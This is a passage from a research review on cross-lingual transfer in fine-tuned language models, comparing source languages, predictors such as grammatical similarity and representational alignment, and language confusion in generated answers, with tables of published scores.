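Ye and colleagues also concluded that the choice of source language matters less as an English-centric model grows. For each target language, they subtracted the score of the model fine-tuned in that language from the scores of the models fine-tuned in other languages. The differences were closer to zero in LLaMA 32.5B than in LLaMA 6.7B. They saw no clear trend in BLOOM, and their results for Pythia were less conclusive than those for LLaMA.

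This method mixes the source spread with the seen-unseen gap, because it compares every source with the target language itself. Their XNLI tables also allow a direct calculation of the source spread:

| Model family | Source languages included | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | All 15 | 21.4 | 20.7 | 12.2 |
| | Without Urdu | 17.2 | 10.5 | 7.2 |
| | Without Urdu, Swahili and Thai | 6.4 | 6.7 | 7.2 |
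| Pythia | All 15 | 19.7 | 23.2 | 21.8 |
| | Without Urdu | 17.8 | 10.8 | 9.0 |
| | Without Urdu, Swahili and Thai | 13.4 | 10.8 | 8.7 |
| BLOOM | All 15 | 19.3 | 21.9 | 19.4 |
| | Without Urdu | 19.3 | 21.9 | 19.4 |
| | Without Urdu, Swahili and Thai | 17.7 | 17.5 | 15.6 |

For LLaMA, the spread across all 15 source languages fell by almost half, nearly all of it between 13 and 32.5 billion parameters. The fall came from the three weakest sources. Between the smallest and largest models, the average score rose by 22 points with Thai examples, 19 with Swahili and 16 with Urdu, but by only 7 with Greek and 6 with English. The spread across the other 12 languages did not fall, because English was the worst of them at every size and did not catch up. Across the remaining 11, the spread was 3.9, 4.8 and 2.7 points, in order of increasing model size.

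With a larger LLaMA, an unusually bad source language hurt transfer less, but English, the usual choice, remained about as far behind the best source language as before. English's rank fell from 12th to 14th only because Thai and Swahili overtook it. This fits Ye and colleagues' explanation that a larger model can learn more easily from other languages.

The Pythia results may support the claim about size better than they first appear to. Leaving out Urdu halves Pythia's spread but barely changes BLOOM's. Dropping languages after seeing the results is risky, but there was independent evidence that the Urdu training set was faulty.

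In the three-language tasks, most of the narrowing occurred because LLaMA 6.7B barely learned LogiQA and XCOPA from Chinese examples, while the larger models did learn from them. After fine-tuning on Chinese, LLaMA 6.7B scored only about 2 points higher on each task than it had before any fine-tuning. The spread between source languages fell sharply in the larger models. On XCOPA, the largest model also scored about 95% in English, which left little room for one source language to beat another. On GSM8K, where all three source languages already worked at 6.7B, the spread did not fall.

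These results are limited evidence for a general claim about size. The decline is clear in only one model family, with three sizes and none below 6.7 billion parameters, and all the models date from 2023 or earlier. Ye and colleagues report one score for each combination of model, source and target, but not how much it would vary if they repeated the fine-tuning. Random variation probably can't explain the 9-point change in the spread or English's consistent deficit, but it could easily explain the order of French and English on the smaller tests.

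### Newer Llama models

Schlenker and colleagues compared English, German and Spanish as source languages for Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with five random seeds for each setting. They kept each model frozen and trained a task adapter, a set of small extra layers inserted throughout the network. They mainly tested whether additional adapters for individual languages improve transfer, but they also included runs with a task adapter alone, which are the relevant ones here.

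There were two tasks. MLQA is a question-answering test in which the model writes an answer taken from a passage, and SIB-200 asks for the topic of a sentence. The tests covered 13 languages, all written in the Latin alphabet. The published averages leave out each model's own source language, so they cover slightly different targets. The averages below instead use the ten languages that never served as sources, calculated from the published scores and multiplied by 100:

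| Task | Model | English examples | German examples | Spanish examples | Source spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Llama 2 | 47.0 | 44.2 | 38.2 | 8.8 |
| | Llama 3.1 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 46.0 | 5.6 |
| Topic classification | Llama 2 | 73.3 | 80.8 | 75.4 | 7.5 |
| | Llama 3.1 | 79.1 | 78.6 | 80.3 | 1.7 |

For Llama 2, the best source depended on the task. English was ahead in question answering, but German was 7.5 points better than English in topic classification, despite making up a tiny share of the pretraining text. For Llama 3.1, Schlenker and colleagues' question-answering scores were higher with German examples than with English ones in all ten languages, which contradicts their conclusion that English was consistently the best source for that task.

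However, German examples led to much worse results in English question answering, where Llama 3.1 scored 35 after fine-tuning on German and 79 after fine-tuning on English. The researchers suspect that the adapter strengthened a bias towards the source language, and that errors in the translated German data lowered the score further. If the average includes English and the other two source languages, English and German examples perform equally well.

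The spread was smaller in Llama 3.1 than in Llama 2 on both tasks, even though the two models are nearly the same size. Llama 3.1 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than seven times as many as Llama 2, probably including much more text in every language. As with mBERT and mT5, better pretraining may have reduced the differences between source languages. The remaining differences in topic classification were small compared with the variation between runs, which was often 3 to 6 points for a single target language.

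Two models of similar size can also differ greatly in how much the source language matters. Chang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Multilingual NLG Evaluation Abilities of LLM-Based Evaluators*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B to grade pieces of text from 1 to 5. They used about 350 examples in one of seven languages, then measured the correlation between the model's grades and human ones in all seven. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement. The averages over the seven test languages are:

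| Source language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Bengali | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Hindi | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Urdu | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| French | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| German | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| English | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Telugu | 0.54 | 0.64 |

(The Bengali average for Llama uses an English score of 0.727, worked out from the published gain, because the printed score repeats the one from before fine-tuning.)

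English was the second-worst source for Llama, and Bengali was the best by a wide margin. For Qwen, all seven sources were within about 0.02 of one another. Qwen was much better at the task before fine-tuning and improved less, which left less room for the sources to differ. With about 150 test items per language and one published score per combination, the order of the Qwen results means very little. The Llama differences are much larger, but a single training run on 350 examples is weak evidence that Bengali is a particularly good source.

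### Does another language force a connection?

These results show that English can be a poor source for an English-centric model, but they don't show that a missing connection between languages is the reason. One result from Schlenker and colleagues suggests that fine-tuning isn't essential to the effect. When they put ten topic-classification examples in Llama 2's prompt instead of training on them, the average score over the same ten target languages was 45 with English examples, 55 with Spanish and 59 with German. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* warns that findings about fine-tuning don't always hold for examples in a prompt, but here English came last with both methods.

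No parameters changed in that experiment, so training can't have tied the task to English. The mixed-language explanation fits better. The topic labels and instructions were in English, and only the German and Spanish examples showed the model how to give an English label to a sentence in another language. With Llama 3.1, the differences between the three languages shrank to about 3 points or less, so the stronger model seems to have needed less help from the examples.

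*How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that a second language helps. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 7B on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning and tested it in 11 languages. With 1,000 English problems, its average accuracy was 54.2%. Adding 1,000 more English problems raised it to 55.8%, while adding Russian translations of the original 1,000 raised it to 57.9%, even though the translations added no new problems.

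Training on the same problems in both languages also worked better than training on different problems in each. If the benefit came only from seeing more languages or more varied problems, the different problems should have worked at least as well. This supports the idea that matching examples help a model connect languages. The gain can't have come mainly from fixing answers in the wrong language, because the model gave these less than 1% of the time in both the English-only and the English-Russian runs.

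However, the mixture still included English. A model fine-tuned only on Greek or German never sees the same problem in two languages, so any connection between them has to come from pretraining. The experiment is a good argument for adding a second language to English examples, but a weaker one for replacing English.

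## What makes one source language better than another?

No single property reliably identifies the best source language. Similar grammar often goes with better transfer after fine-tuning, but so do plentiful pretraining text and good training examples, and their effects are hard to separate. Measurements of the model's internal representations predict the best source at least as well as linguistic features do, but they are still often wrong.

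To test whether a property of a language pair predicts transfer, researchers usually score a model on many pairs of source and target languages and calculate the correlation (from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship) between the property and the scores. This can mislead, because models score well on some target languages whatever the source. A property that these easy targets share will correlate with the scores even if it is useless for choosing a source. Developers normally know which target language they need, so they want to compare sources for that target.

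### Target languages differ more than source languages

*Donors and Recipients* used LoRA to fine-tune nine Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on one task in one language at a time. Each run used at most 300 examples. The tasks were four multiple-choice tests in 11 languages, and the examples had the same content in every language. On average, fine-tuning raised scores on the same task in the other languages by 1.25 points, about 62% of the gain in the source language.

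Most of that average comes from TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model avoids common misconceptions. Scores on it rose by 3.91 points, compared with an average of about 0.36 on the other three tests. For each language, the table shows the average gain in other languages when it was the source, and its own average gain when other languages were the source.

| Language | Gain as a source | Gain as a target |
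|---|---|---|
| English | 1.53 | 1.30 |
| Portuguese | 1.50 | 1.21 |
| French | 1.47 | 1.05 |
| Indonesian | 1.33 | 1.11 |
| German | 1.27 | 1.46 |
| Chinese | 1.25 | 1.19 |
| Italian | 1.24 | 1.69 |
| Spanish | 1.18 | 2.13 |
| Arabic | 0.99 | 1.14 |
| Hindi | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Bengali | 0.97 | 0.60 |

English was the strongest source and Bengali the weakest, but they differed by only 0.56 points. The gap between the best and worst targets was nearly three times as large. Spanish was a slightly better source than it appears, because its average leaves out Spanish itself, the target that gained the most. English's lead over Spanish falls from 0.35 points to 0.27 when only the nine targets they share are counted.

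The ranking of the sources was not very stable across the four tests either. Three of the tests are machine translations, while the fourth, Global-MMLU, has human-checked translations. The ranking on Global-MMLU had a correlation of only 0.46 with the ranking on the other three.

In the same study, the target accounted for 75.4% of the variation in these gains and the source for 8.8%. The first figure probably includes differences between tasks, since average gains varied far more between tests than between languages. On Global-MMLU alone, where the targets differed only in language, the shares were 52.3% and 14.2%. The target language still seems to explain more of the variation than the source language, but by a smaller margin than in the overall figures.

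### Similar grammar and common ancestry

Researchers usually measure similarity with URIEL, a database that converts linguists' descriptions of languages into distances. Syntactic distance compares features such as word order, and genetic distance measures how far apart two languages are on the family tree. Other distances compare the languages' sounds and where they are spoken.

In *Donors and Recipients*, gains were larger between languages with similar syntax (the correlation between syntactic distance and gain was −0.61). Having similar sound systems mattered much less. Spanish gained most from Portuguese and Italian, by 2.99 and 2.90 points, and Hindi gained most from Bengali.

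But a close relative was not always a good source. French gained 1.61 points from English but only 0.87 from Spanish and 0.85 from Italian. Bengali gained more from English and Chinese than from Hindi. Some of the overall correlation may also come from the target languages, since Hindi and Bengali differ in word order from most of the other languages tested and gained little from almost any source.

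Whether linguistic closeness predicts transfer seems to depend on the type of task. Lauscher and colleagues reported in 2020 that it did for part-of-speech tagging, grammatical parsing and named entity recognition, which depend heavily on sentence structure. Yamauchi and Katsurai found no such pattern when they fine-tuned models to label the sentences of research abstracts. The correlation was 0.09 for mBERT, −0.04 for Qwen 2.5 3B and 0.28 for Gemma 2 2B. The Gemma correlation was no longer significant after they adjusted for how well each model did in the source language.

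Grammatical features can also predict transfer when overall grammatical similarity does not. Harmsen, Garst and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies*, studied pretraining rather than fine-tuning. They used 387 grammatical features to try to predict existing measurements, covering 24 languages, of how much text in one language helps a model learn another. When their program was tested on languages not used to develop it, its predictions had a correlation of 0.71 with the measurements. The correlation was 0.04 for a simpler predictor that used only the overall grammatical similarity of the two languages.

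The features probably helped the program recognise which kinds of language tend to be good sources or good targets, whatever they are paired with. A single grammatical feature was enough for a correlation of 0.47. A similar program that used script, language family, region and the size of each language's Wikipedia instead of grammar reached 0.62. With so few languages, the researchers could not show that grammar was better.

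### Shared script and vocabulary

Script is the easiest predictor to measure, since two languages either share one or don't. Vocabulary overlap is the proportion of word fragments that appear in texts of both languages. It seems helpful because a model might apply what it has learned about a fragment in one language to the same fragment in another.

The evidence that a shared vocabulary or script helps transfer is weaker than one would expect. Ebrahimi and colleagues note that two of the first studies of mBERT disagreed. Pires and colleagues found no correlation between vocabulary overlap and transfer, while Wu and Dredze found a positive one. In Harmsen and colleagues' pretraining data, languages with the same script helped each other more on average. Yet a predictor that used only script had a correlation of 0.14 with the measurements, and the grammar-based program worked at least as well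 for languages with different scripts as for those with the same script.

Transfer between two languages is often better in one direction than in the other. In Yamauchi and Katsurai's experiments, Qwen had an F1 score of 0.64 in Chinese after fine-tuning on Japanese, but only 0.45 in Japanese after fine-tuning on Chinese. Neither a shared script nor grammatical distance can explain such a difference, because both are the same in either direction.

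### The amount of pretraining text

A model might learn a task better from a language that made up much of its pretraining data. Researchers often estimate how much data a language had from the size of its Wikipedia or its share of Common Crawl.

Goworek and Dubossarsky (2025), in *Multilinguality Does not Make Sense*, studied a task that depends on meaning, in which a model classifies whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. "Date," for example, can mean a romantic evening or a day on the calendar. They fine-tuned several models and found that accuracy for mBERT and XLM-R generally correlated strongly with the amount of pretraining text in the *target* language. Syntactic similarity between the source and target languages had a weaker and less consistent correlation with accuracy.

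Syntactic similarity was also highly correlated with the amount of pretraining text, which makes the amount of text a confound. Many of the languages with the most text online are European and fairly similar to English. If a model fine-tuned on English does well in German and badly in Telugu, the cause could be grammar, the amount of pretraining text in each language, or both. A comparison that measures only grammar will attribute the whole difference to grammar.

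The effect of pretraining text in the *source* language is less clear. When Goworek and Dubossarsky fine-tuned XLM-R on 8,750 examples each in English, German and French, English was the best source on seven of eight tests. On one French test, accuracy was 84.1% after fine-tuning on English examples and 73.7% after fine-tuning on French ones.

English's dominance in pretraining could explain this, but Goworek and Dubossarsky suspect that the English examples were better. The quality of such data varies. In one collection they used, people answered 97% of the Persian questions correctly but only 74% of the German ones, which suggests that many of the German labels were doubtful.

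They also tested MuRIL, a model pretrained only on English and 16 Indian languages. Fine-tuning it on French, German or even Chinese still improved its results in Hindi. A source language evidently doesn't need much pretraining text to be useful, at least for this task.

*Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (Idris, Mitra and Eiselen, 2026) found a similar pattern in African languages. Scores were 25% to 27% higher in target languages that were in the model's pretraining data than in those that weren't. Whether the source language was in that data mattered less.

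For transfer during pretraining, the amount of English text may account for much of English's reputation as a good source. English was the best source on average in the data that Harmsen and colleagues used, but it fell behind Marathi and Filipino after they adjusted for Wikipedia size, script, ancestry and geography. When they repeated the analysis, English consistently lost the lead, but the language in first place changed, so the results give little reason to choose Marathi.

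### How well the model performs in the source language

A more direct approach is to fine-tune the model on a source language and measure its score on a test in that same language. Yamauchi and Katsurai found that this score was the strongest predictor of how well the model did in other languages. The correlation was 0.86 for mBERT, 0.72 for Llama 3.2 3B, 0.71 for Gemma and 0.49 for Qwen.

This fits Ye and colleagues' smallest LLaMA, which barely learned two tasks from Chinese examples and so had little to transfer. But a low score in the source language can also come from problems with the examples. The Russian abstracts had no background sentences, so Russian might have been a weak source even for a model fluent in it.

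Yamauchi and Katsurai therefore looked for properties that still predicted transfer after they adjusted for the source-language score. The most consistent predictor was how similar the source and target languages' datasets were in their proportions of the five sentence labels. Its adjusted correlation with transfer was 0.41 for Llama, 0.35 for mBERT and 0.25 for Qwen, but was not significant for Gemma.

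Chinese and Russian, for example, are unrelated and use different scripts, but the abstracts in both languages almost always begin with the objective and leave out the background. Qwen scored 0.61 in Russian after fine-tuning on Chinese, compared with an average of 0.53 across all pairs of different languages. This advantage comes from how people write abstracts for particular journals and databases, not from the languages themselves, so the two languages might be a poor match on another task.

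### Alignment inside the model

Cross-lingual alignment is the similarity between a model's internal representations of a sentence and its translation. High alignment should help transfer, because a rule the model learns from the source sentences would then also apply to their translations. Unlike grammatical distance, alignment can differ between models.

Idris and colleagues measured it with 1,012 sentences that translators had rendered into all the languages. A model converts each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers representing it, and the similarity of two vectors can be calculated. Their best measure, the cosine gap, is

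gap = (average similarity of a sentence and its translation) − (average similarity of all pairs of sentences in the two languages).

The subtraction is necessary because many models give all sentences rather similar vectors. An average similarity of 0.95 between translations suggests that the languages are well aligned only if randomly paired sentences score much lower. If those pairs average 0.94, the model hardly distinguishes a translation from an unrelated sentence.

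The researchers then fine-tuned three encoder models in up to 12 African languages, covering 816 combinations of model, task, source and target. In named entity recognition and part-of-speech tagging, the correlation between the gap and the transfer score ranged from 0.37 to 0.60 and averaged 0.50. The correlation between genetic distance and the transfer score averaged 0.44, ignoring the minus sign, though genetic distance was the better predictor for one of the three models. The results for sentiment analysis of tweets were inconclusive.

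They also used the gap to pick a source for each target, which is the test that matters most to a developer. In the two labelling tasks, the source with the largest gap was the best one 25% to 50% of the time, depending on the model and task, compared with about 10% for a random choice. So alignment is useful for making a shortlist, but a developer would still have to fine-tune on several candidates to find the best.

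Alignment is also a poor way to compare models. When Idris and colleagues combined the named entity results from all three models, the correlation fell to −0.18. The model with the largest gaps had the lowest scores, which hid the positive relationship within each model.

### Ranking sources from the model's own representations

Programs that rank source languages combine several features. The best-known early one is LangRank, which Lin and colleagues released in 2019. It uses hand-designed features, such as word overlap, dataset size and linguistic distance, and learned how to weight them from earlier transfer experiments. The most useful features depended on the task. Dataset size and vocabulary variety mattered most for part-of-speech tagging, while geographic and syntactic distance mattered most for linking names to database entries.

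Ebrahimi and colleagues' method, NN-Rank, uses no linguistic features. It needs a multilingual model and some text in each language, but no labels. It works as follows:

1. The program runs text in the target language through the model and saves the vector for every word fragment. It takes these vectors from the eighth layer, because the middle layers tend to match words across languages best.
2. It does the same with text from every available source dataset.
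3. For each target fragment, it finds the five source fragments with the most similar vectors. Each of the five counts as one vote for the dataset it came from.
4. It ranks the datasets by their total votes.

For the French word "probablement" (probably), the five nearest fragments were the Italian "probabilmente", the English "likely", the Slovenian "verjetno", the Catalan "probablement" and the Portuguese "provavelmente", so each of those languages received one vote. The English and Slovenian words look nothing like the French one, and a measure of vocabulary overlap would have missed them. For the French ending "-isation", Spanish and Catalan received two votes each and Portuguese received one.

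The researchers compared the predicted rankings with the results of fine-tuning on every dataset. The ranking score below is out of 100 and is highest when the best sources come first. The task score is the average accuracy or F1 that mBERT achieved with the five top-ranked sources.

| Task | Source datasets | Ranking score, NN-Rank | Ranking score, LangRank | Task score, NN-Rank | Task score, LangRank |
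|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | Large only | 62.9 | 36.5 | 74.6 | 70.6 |
| | All | 44.5 | 9.0 | 73.4 | 58.7 |
| Named entity recognition | Large only | 47.9 | 28.6 | 60.8 | 57.5 |
| | All | 44.1 | 25.9 | 59.6 | 57.1 |

NN-Rank ranked sources far better than LangRank in every case, but task scores usually improved by only 2.5 to 4 points. Several sources often transfer about equally well, so putting them in the wrong order makes little difference. The gain was much larger for part-of-speech tagging with all datasets, at almost 15 points. NN-Rank consistently put the worst sources near the bottom of its rankings, while LangRank put them almost anywhere. Retraining LangRank on results from mBERT and XLM-R didn't improve its task scores.

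The method needs little text. With 25 randomly chosen target fragments, the ranking score for part-of-speech tagging was typically 93% of what it was with all the data. But the text should be of the same kind in every language. When the researchers used the Bible for both source and target languages, NN-Rank and LangRank led to similar scores in named entity recognition. When they used the Bible for the target and Wikipedia for the sources, LangRank's choices were slightly better. This suggests that some of the votes reflect similar subject matter or style rather than similarity between languages.

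NN-Rank can also overlook a good source. It didn't rank one Finnish dataset highly, even though that dataset was among the five best sources for seven test datasets, in languages such as Korean and Turkish. Ebrahimi and colleagues think mBERT represents this dataset poorly. They tested only two small encoders on two labelling tasks, so it is unclear how well NN-Rank would work for a large model that generates text.

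### Examples in the prompt

Linguistic similarity is a much weaker predictor when the examples are in the prompt. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* tested six models with up to 4 billion parameters on seven tasks, with four examples in each prompt and up to 18 languages. In most combinations of model and task, performance did not correlate strongly with similarity of syntax, ancestry or sounds.

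Alignment did considerably better, although the strength of the relationship varied. The researchers measured it with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which is higher when sentences that are close together in one language are also close in the other. Its success is surprising because the same measure had an average correlation of only 0.10 in Idris and colleagues' study. The models, languages and methods all differed, so it is hard to know why the results did too. The correlations for prompts also include every pair of languages, and targets that a model represents well may have both high alignment and high scores with any source. If alignment matters, the choice of source could depend on model size, since larger models may align languages better.

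The same study reports that strong target languages are weak sources, with a correlation of −0.93. English, Spanish, German and Italian had high scores as targets but were among the weakest sources, while Thai, Telugu and Bengali were the reverse. Much of this correlation could arise because the researchers left each language out of its own average as a source, which penalises languages that are easy targets.

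Suppose a model always scores 90 in English, 70 in German and 50 in Swahili, whatever the language of the fine-tuning examples. If each source is scored by its average over the other two languages, English gets 60, German 70 and Swahili 80. The correlation between a language's scores as source and as target is then exactly −1, even though the source makes no difference. The same problem may partly explain the study's finding that languages with little data and non-Latin scripts make the best sources.

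There is still some evidence against English. It was the worst source about 16% of the time, compared with the roughly 9% expected by chance given the numbers of languages in these tests. Examples in the target language do seem to have an advantage. The target language was its own best source 24% of the time, which the study presents as low but is nearly three times the rate expected by chance.

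## Does the source language matter more when the model must write its answers?

Fine-tuning in a single language is riskier when a model must write its answers, because the model may learn to write only in that language. A few examples in other languages are often enough to prevent this. Most studies compare English alone with English plus other languages. There is much less evidence on which single language is best, though English came first in the broadest comparison.

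In most of the experiments so far, the model only had to choose an answer. A sentiment classifier can give "I am happy" and "Je suis content" the same label, since both are positive. But a chatbot that receives a question in French has to find the answer and also write it in French. After fine-tuning on English examples, it may find the right answer but write it in English. Researchers use the term "language confusion" for answering in a language other than the one the user wrote in or asked for.

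### Measuring language confusion

Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, created a test of 7,100 prompts covering 15 languages. In 2,600 of them, the user writes in one language and expects a reply in the same language. The other 4,500 are English prompts that ask for a reply in another language. A language-identification program checks each line of the reply, and a simpler check looks for stray words. The two main measures are:

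line-level pass rate = (replies with every line in the right language) ÷ (all replies)

word-level pass rate = (replies with no stray words) ÷ (replies that passed the line-level check)

The word-level check looks for English words in languages with non-Latin scripts. In languages that use the Latin alphabet, it only looks for characters from other scripts, so it would miss an English word in a German sentence.

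*TLPO* (2026) also reports a "word pass rate", but defines it as the share of all words that pass. If every reply had 100 words and one word in each failed, the rate would be 99% by this definition and 0% by the earlier one. Neither definition measures the quality of the answers.

Marchisio and colleagues also tested the effect of English examples directly. They fine-tuned the base version of Command R, a model with 35 billion parameters from the company Cohere, and obtained these line-level pass rates:

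| Fine-tuning examples | Replying in the language of the prompt | Replying in another language on request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 1.1 |
| English only | 77.8 | 78.3 |
| 90% English, 10% other languages | 98.3 | 78.2 |

English examples made the model much better at following an explicit request such as "Reply in French", but worse at replying in French to a French prompt that didn't specify a reply language. When 10% of the examples were in other languages, that problem almost disappeared.

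### Twelve source languages for PaLM 2

Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024) made the broadest comparison of single source languages for tasks where the model writes its answers, in *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*. They studied instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on many kinds of requests and answers instead of one task. They used PaLM 2-S, which Google had pretrained on hundreds of languages. They translated 4,640 English examples into 11 other languages with Google Translate, then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model in each of the 12 languages.

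Each model answered 617 requests in every language. A larger PaLM 2 model then compared each answer with one from the model fine-tuned in the target language. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. An answer scored 1 if it won both times, 0.5 if the two judgments differed and 0 if it lost both times. An average of 50% means the source language worked as well as the target language. In four languages, the PaLM 2 model's judgments matched people's 75% to 79.5% of the time, while people agreed with one another 79% to 85% of the time.

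English had the highest average score as a source language, and Italian and Spanish also did consistently well. Hindi had the lowest average, but still scored over 30% in 9 of the 11 other languages. A source language's score correlated only weakly with its amount of pretraining text (0.22, excluding English). A separate test of seven Slavic languages found no clear benefit from using a source language that was closely related to the target or shared its script. Slovak was a worse source for Czech than the other five languages, even though Slovak and Czech speakers can largely understand each other.

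Translation may explain part of English's lead. On XNLI, original English examples were probably a disadvantage, because the tests in other languages were translations. But when a model learns to write, it imitates the answers in its training examples, and only the English-tuned model was trained on answers that were not machine translations. The experiment therefore can't show whether English would still do better than Italian or Spanish if native speakers of those languages had written equally good answers.

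Language confusion was rare in these models. Shaham and colleagues checked 240 replies from models fine-tuned in a language other than the prompt's, and 239 were in the right language. They attribute this to PaLM 2's multilingual pretraining.

Even so, replacing just 40 of the English examples with examples spread over the 11 other languages clearly improved the answers in those languages. In a similar experiment with five added languages, answers also improved in six languages that had no examples. When the researchers divided a fixed number of examples among more languages, results in the unseen languages improved until there were about four source languages.

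Much of this gain probably comes from better answers, not just from fewer replies in the wrong language. However, only about 20 of the 240 checked replies would have come from the English-tuned model, too few to rule out that it occasionally replies in the wrong language.

### English-centric models needed a second language

Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich (2023), in *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots*, ran a similar experiment on models trained mostly on English. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 3,200 English conversations, then repeated the training with some of the conversations replaced by ones in other languages. Each added language replaced 200 English conversations, up to a total of six languages including English. The effect depended on the task:

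| Task | What the model had to produce | Effect of adding languages |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | A free-form answer | Large gain from the second language, little or none after the third |
| Sentence simplification | A rewritten sentence | Much the same, if the instructions were in the target language |
| Question answering (XQuAD) | Words from a passage | Small gain in some languages |
| Commonsense questions (X-CSQA) | The letter of an option | No consistent gain |
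| Natural language inference (XNLI) | A choice among fixed options | No gain |

In chat, multilingual fine-tuning helped languages without any fine-tuning examples about as much as those with examples, except for Greek, Hindi and Icelandic, which had very little pretraining text. The fine-tuned model usually replied in these three languages, but the replies were mostly nonsense. Llama 2 70B gave much better answers than the 7B model, but it also needed a second fine-tuning language to do well across languages.

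The scoring exaggerates the difference between chat and the other tasks. GPT-3.5 graded the chat answers from 1 to 6, but it sometimes didn't penalize replies for being in the wrong language, so Kew and colleagues gave all such replies a 1. Part of the gain in chat therefore comes from replying in the right language. On XNLI, fine-tuning on conversations didn't noticeably improve results in any language, including English, so there was no gain to transfer to other languages.

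Chen, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Monolingual or Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, measured the two effects separately. They fine-tuned models on either 52,000 English instructions or a sample of the same size drawn from nine languages, then tested them on 50 prompts per language. GPT-3.5 graded the answers, and the researchers changed the grade to 0 if the answer was in the wrong language. This lowered the English-tuned models' scores far more than the others', which means that many of the English-tuned models' answers were reasonable but in the wrong language.

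After the correction, the English-tuned models generally scored reasonably well in French and Spanish but very low in Bulgarian, Russian and Chinese. The models fine-tuned on the mixed sample did much better across languages with the same amount of training.

Both studies provide strong evidence against fine-tuning an English-centric chatbot only on English. Neither tested whether another single language would be better, for example by fine-tuning a model only on Spanish and asking it questions in Russian.

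### Why one source language can harm writing

Li and Murray (2023), in *Why Does Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Generation Fail?*, proposed that making a model's representations of different languages more alike helps classification but harms writing. They fine-tuned mT5-Base on one language at a time and measured this similarity. Fine-tuning on English increased it in both classification tasks and summarisation.

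Their explanation depends on how often a sentence and its translation require the same output. They call this the label overlap:

d = (number of translated pairs that require the same output) ÷ (number of translated pairs)

In sentence classification, d is 100%, so similar representations help. In a set of article summaries in five languages, d was only 0.13%, and most of that came from numbers and names. If the model represented an English article and its French translation identically, the representation would not indicate which language to write in.

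The correlations fit this explanation better for some tasks than for others. Transfer tended to be better when representations were more similar in part-of-speech tagging (a correlation of 0.89) and in judging whether two sentences mean the same thing (0.91). For writing titles, story endings and summaries, the correlation was negative and much weaker, at −0.33 to −0.39.

Li and Murray then tested whether a second source language would prevent the problem. They fine-tuned mT5-Base to write titles for news stories, using the same total number of examples each time. The table shows how confident a language-identification program was, out of 100, that the resulting titles were in German or in the language of the story:

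| Source languages | French stories: German | French stories: French | Spanish stories: German | Spanish stories: Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 67.7 | 20.5 | 73.6 | 18.8 |
| German and English | 15.2 | 76.2 | 14.9 | 78.4 |
| German and Chinese | 9.8 | 88.2 | 11.2 | 86.4 |

After fine-tuning on German alone, mT5 wrote mostly German titles for French and Spanish stories. This problem therefore isn't specific to English as the source language, or to English-centric models, since mT5 is multilingual. Adding a second source language largely solved it, and Chinese worked better than English.

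The titles themselves improved much less. For French stories, adding Chinese examples to German ones raised ROUGE-L, which measures a title's overlap with a reference title, from 23.9 to 24.9, while adding English lowered it to 22.3. These small changes are puzzling, because a German title should overlap very little with a French one. Adding Chinese examples to English ones helped more, raising the French score from 25.3 to 27.4.

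The result also has a simpler explanation that doesn't involve similar representations. If all the training examples are in German, "always write in German" and "write in the language of the input" fit them equally well. If some are in German and some in Chinese, only the second rule fits them all. Both explanations predict that adding a second language will help, so the fact that it does help doesn't show which is right.

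Neither English nor German was consistently the better single source language in these experiments. In summarisation, German gave scores 1.7 to 3.2 ROUGE-L points higher than English when the target was French, Italian, Czech or Dutch, but 1.4 points lower when it was Thai. In title writing, English was better by about 1 point in Spanish, French and Chinese.

### Do newer models still have the problem?

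Recent chat models reply in the wrong language much less often than those of 2023. In the test by Marchisio and colleagues, the chat version of Llama 3 70B had a line-level pass rate of 46.0% when it was expected to reply in the language of the prompt, while its successor, Llama 3.1 70B, reached 99.0%. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar improvement between the 8-billion-parameter versions. A version of Llama 3 8B with multilingual instruction tuning was also nearly perfect, so the model could reply in the right language after suitable fine-tuning.

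But fine-tuning a newer base model in English can still cause the problem. Rahmati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *CoCo-CoLa*, fine-tuned four such models to answer factual questions from memory. They made one version of each model for each of seven languages, then compared the English-tuned version with the version tuned in the language of the question. They excluded questions whose answer is the same in both languages and counted correct answers in either language. They also calculated the share of correct answers that were in the language of the question:

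share = (correct answers in the question's language) ÷ (correct answers in that language or in English)

The averages over the six languages other than English, calculated from the published scores, are:

| Model | Correct in either language, English-tuned | Correct in either language, target-tuned | Share in question's language, before tuning | Share in question's language, English-tuned | Share in question's language, target-tuned |
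|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49.6 | 52.2 | 51.1 | 12.0 | 91.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.7 | 51.1 | 53.8 | 15.4 | 86.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.7 | 60.5 | 47.7 | 14.7 | 92.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.1 | 52.2 | 54.1 | 11.0 | 89.8 |

Models fine-tuned on English examples found the answers about as well as models fine-tuned on target-language examples, but the English-tuned models wrote most of their correct answers in English. If only answers in the language of the question counted, Llama 3.1 8B would score about 6% after English tuning and 47% after tuning in the target language. The measured effect of the source language therefore depends heavily on whether the test accepts English answers.

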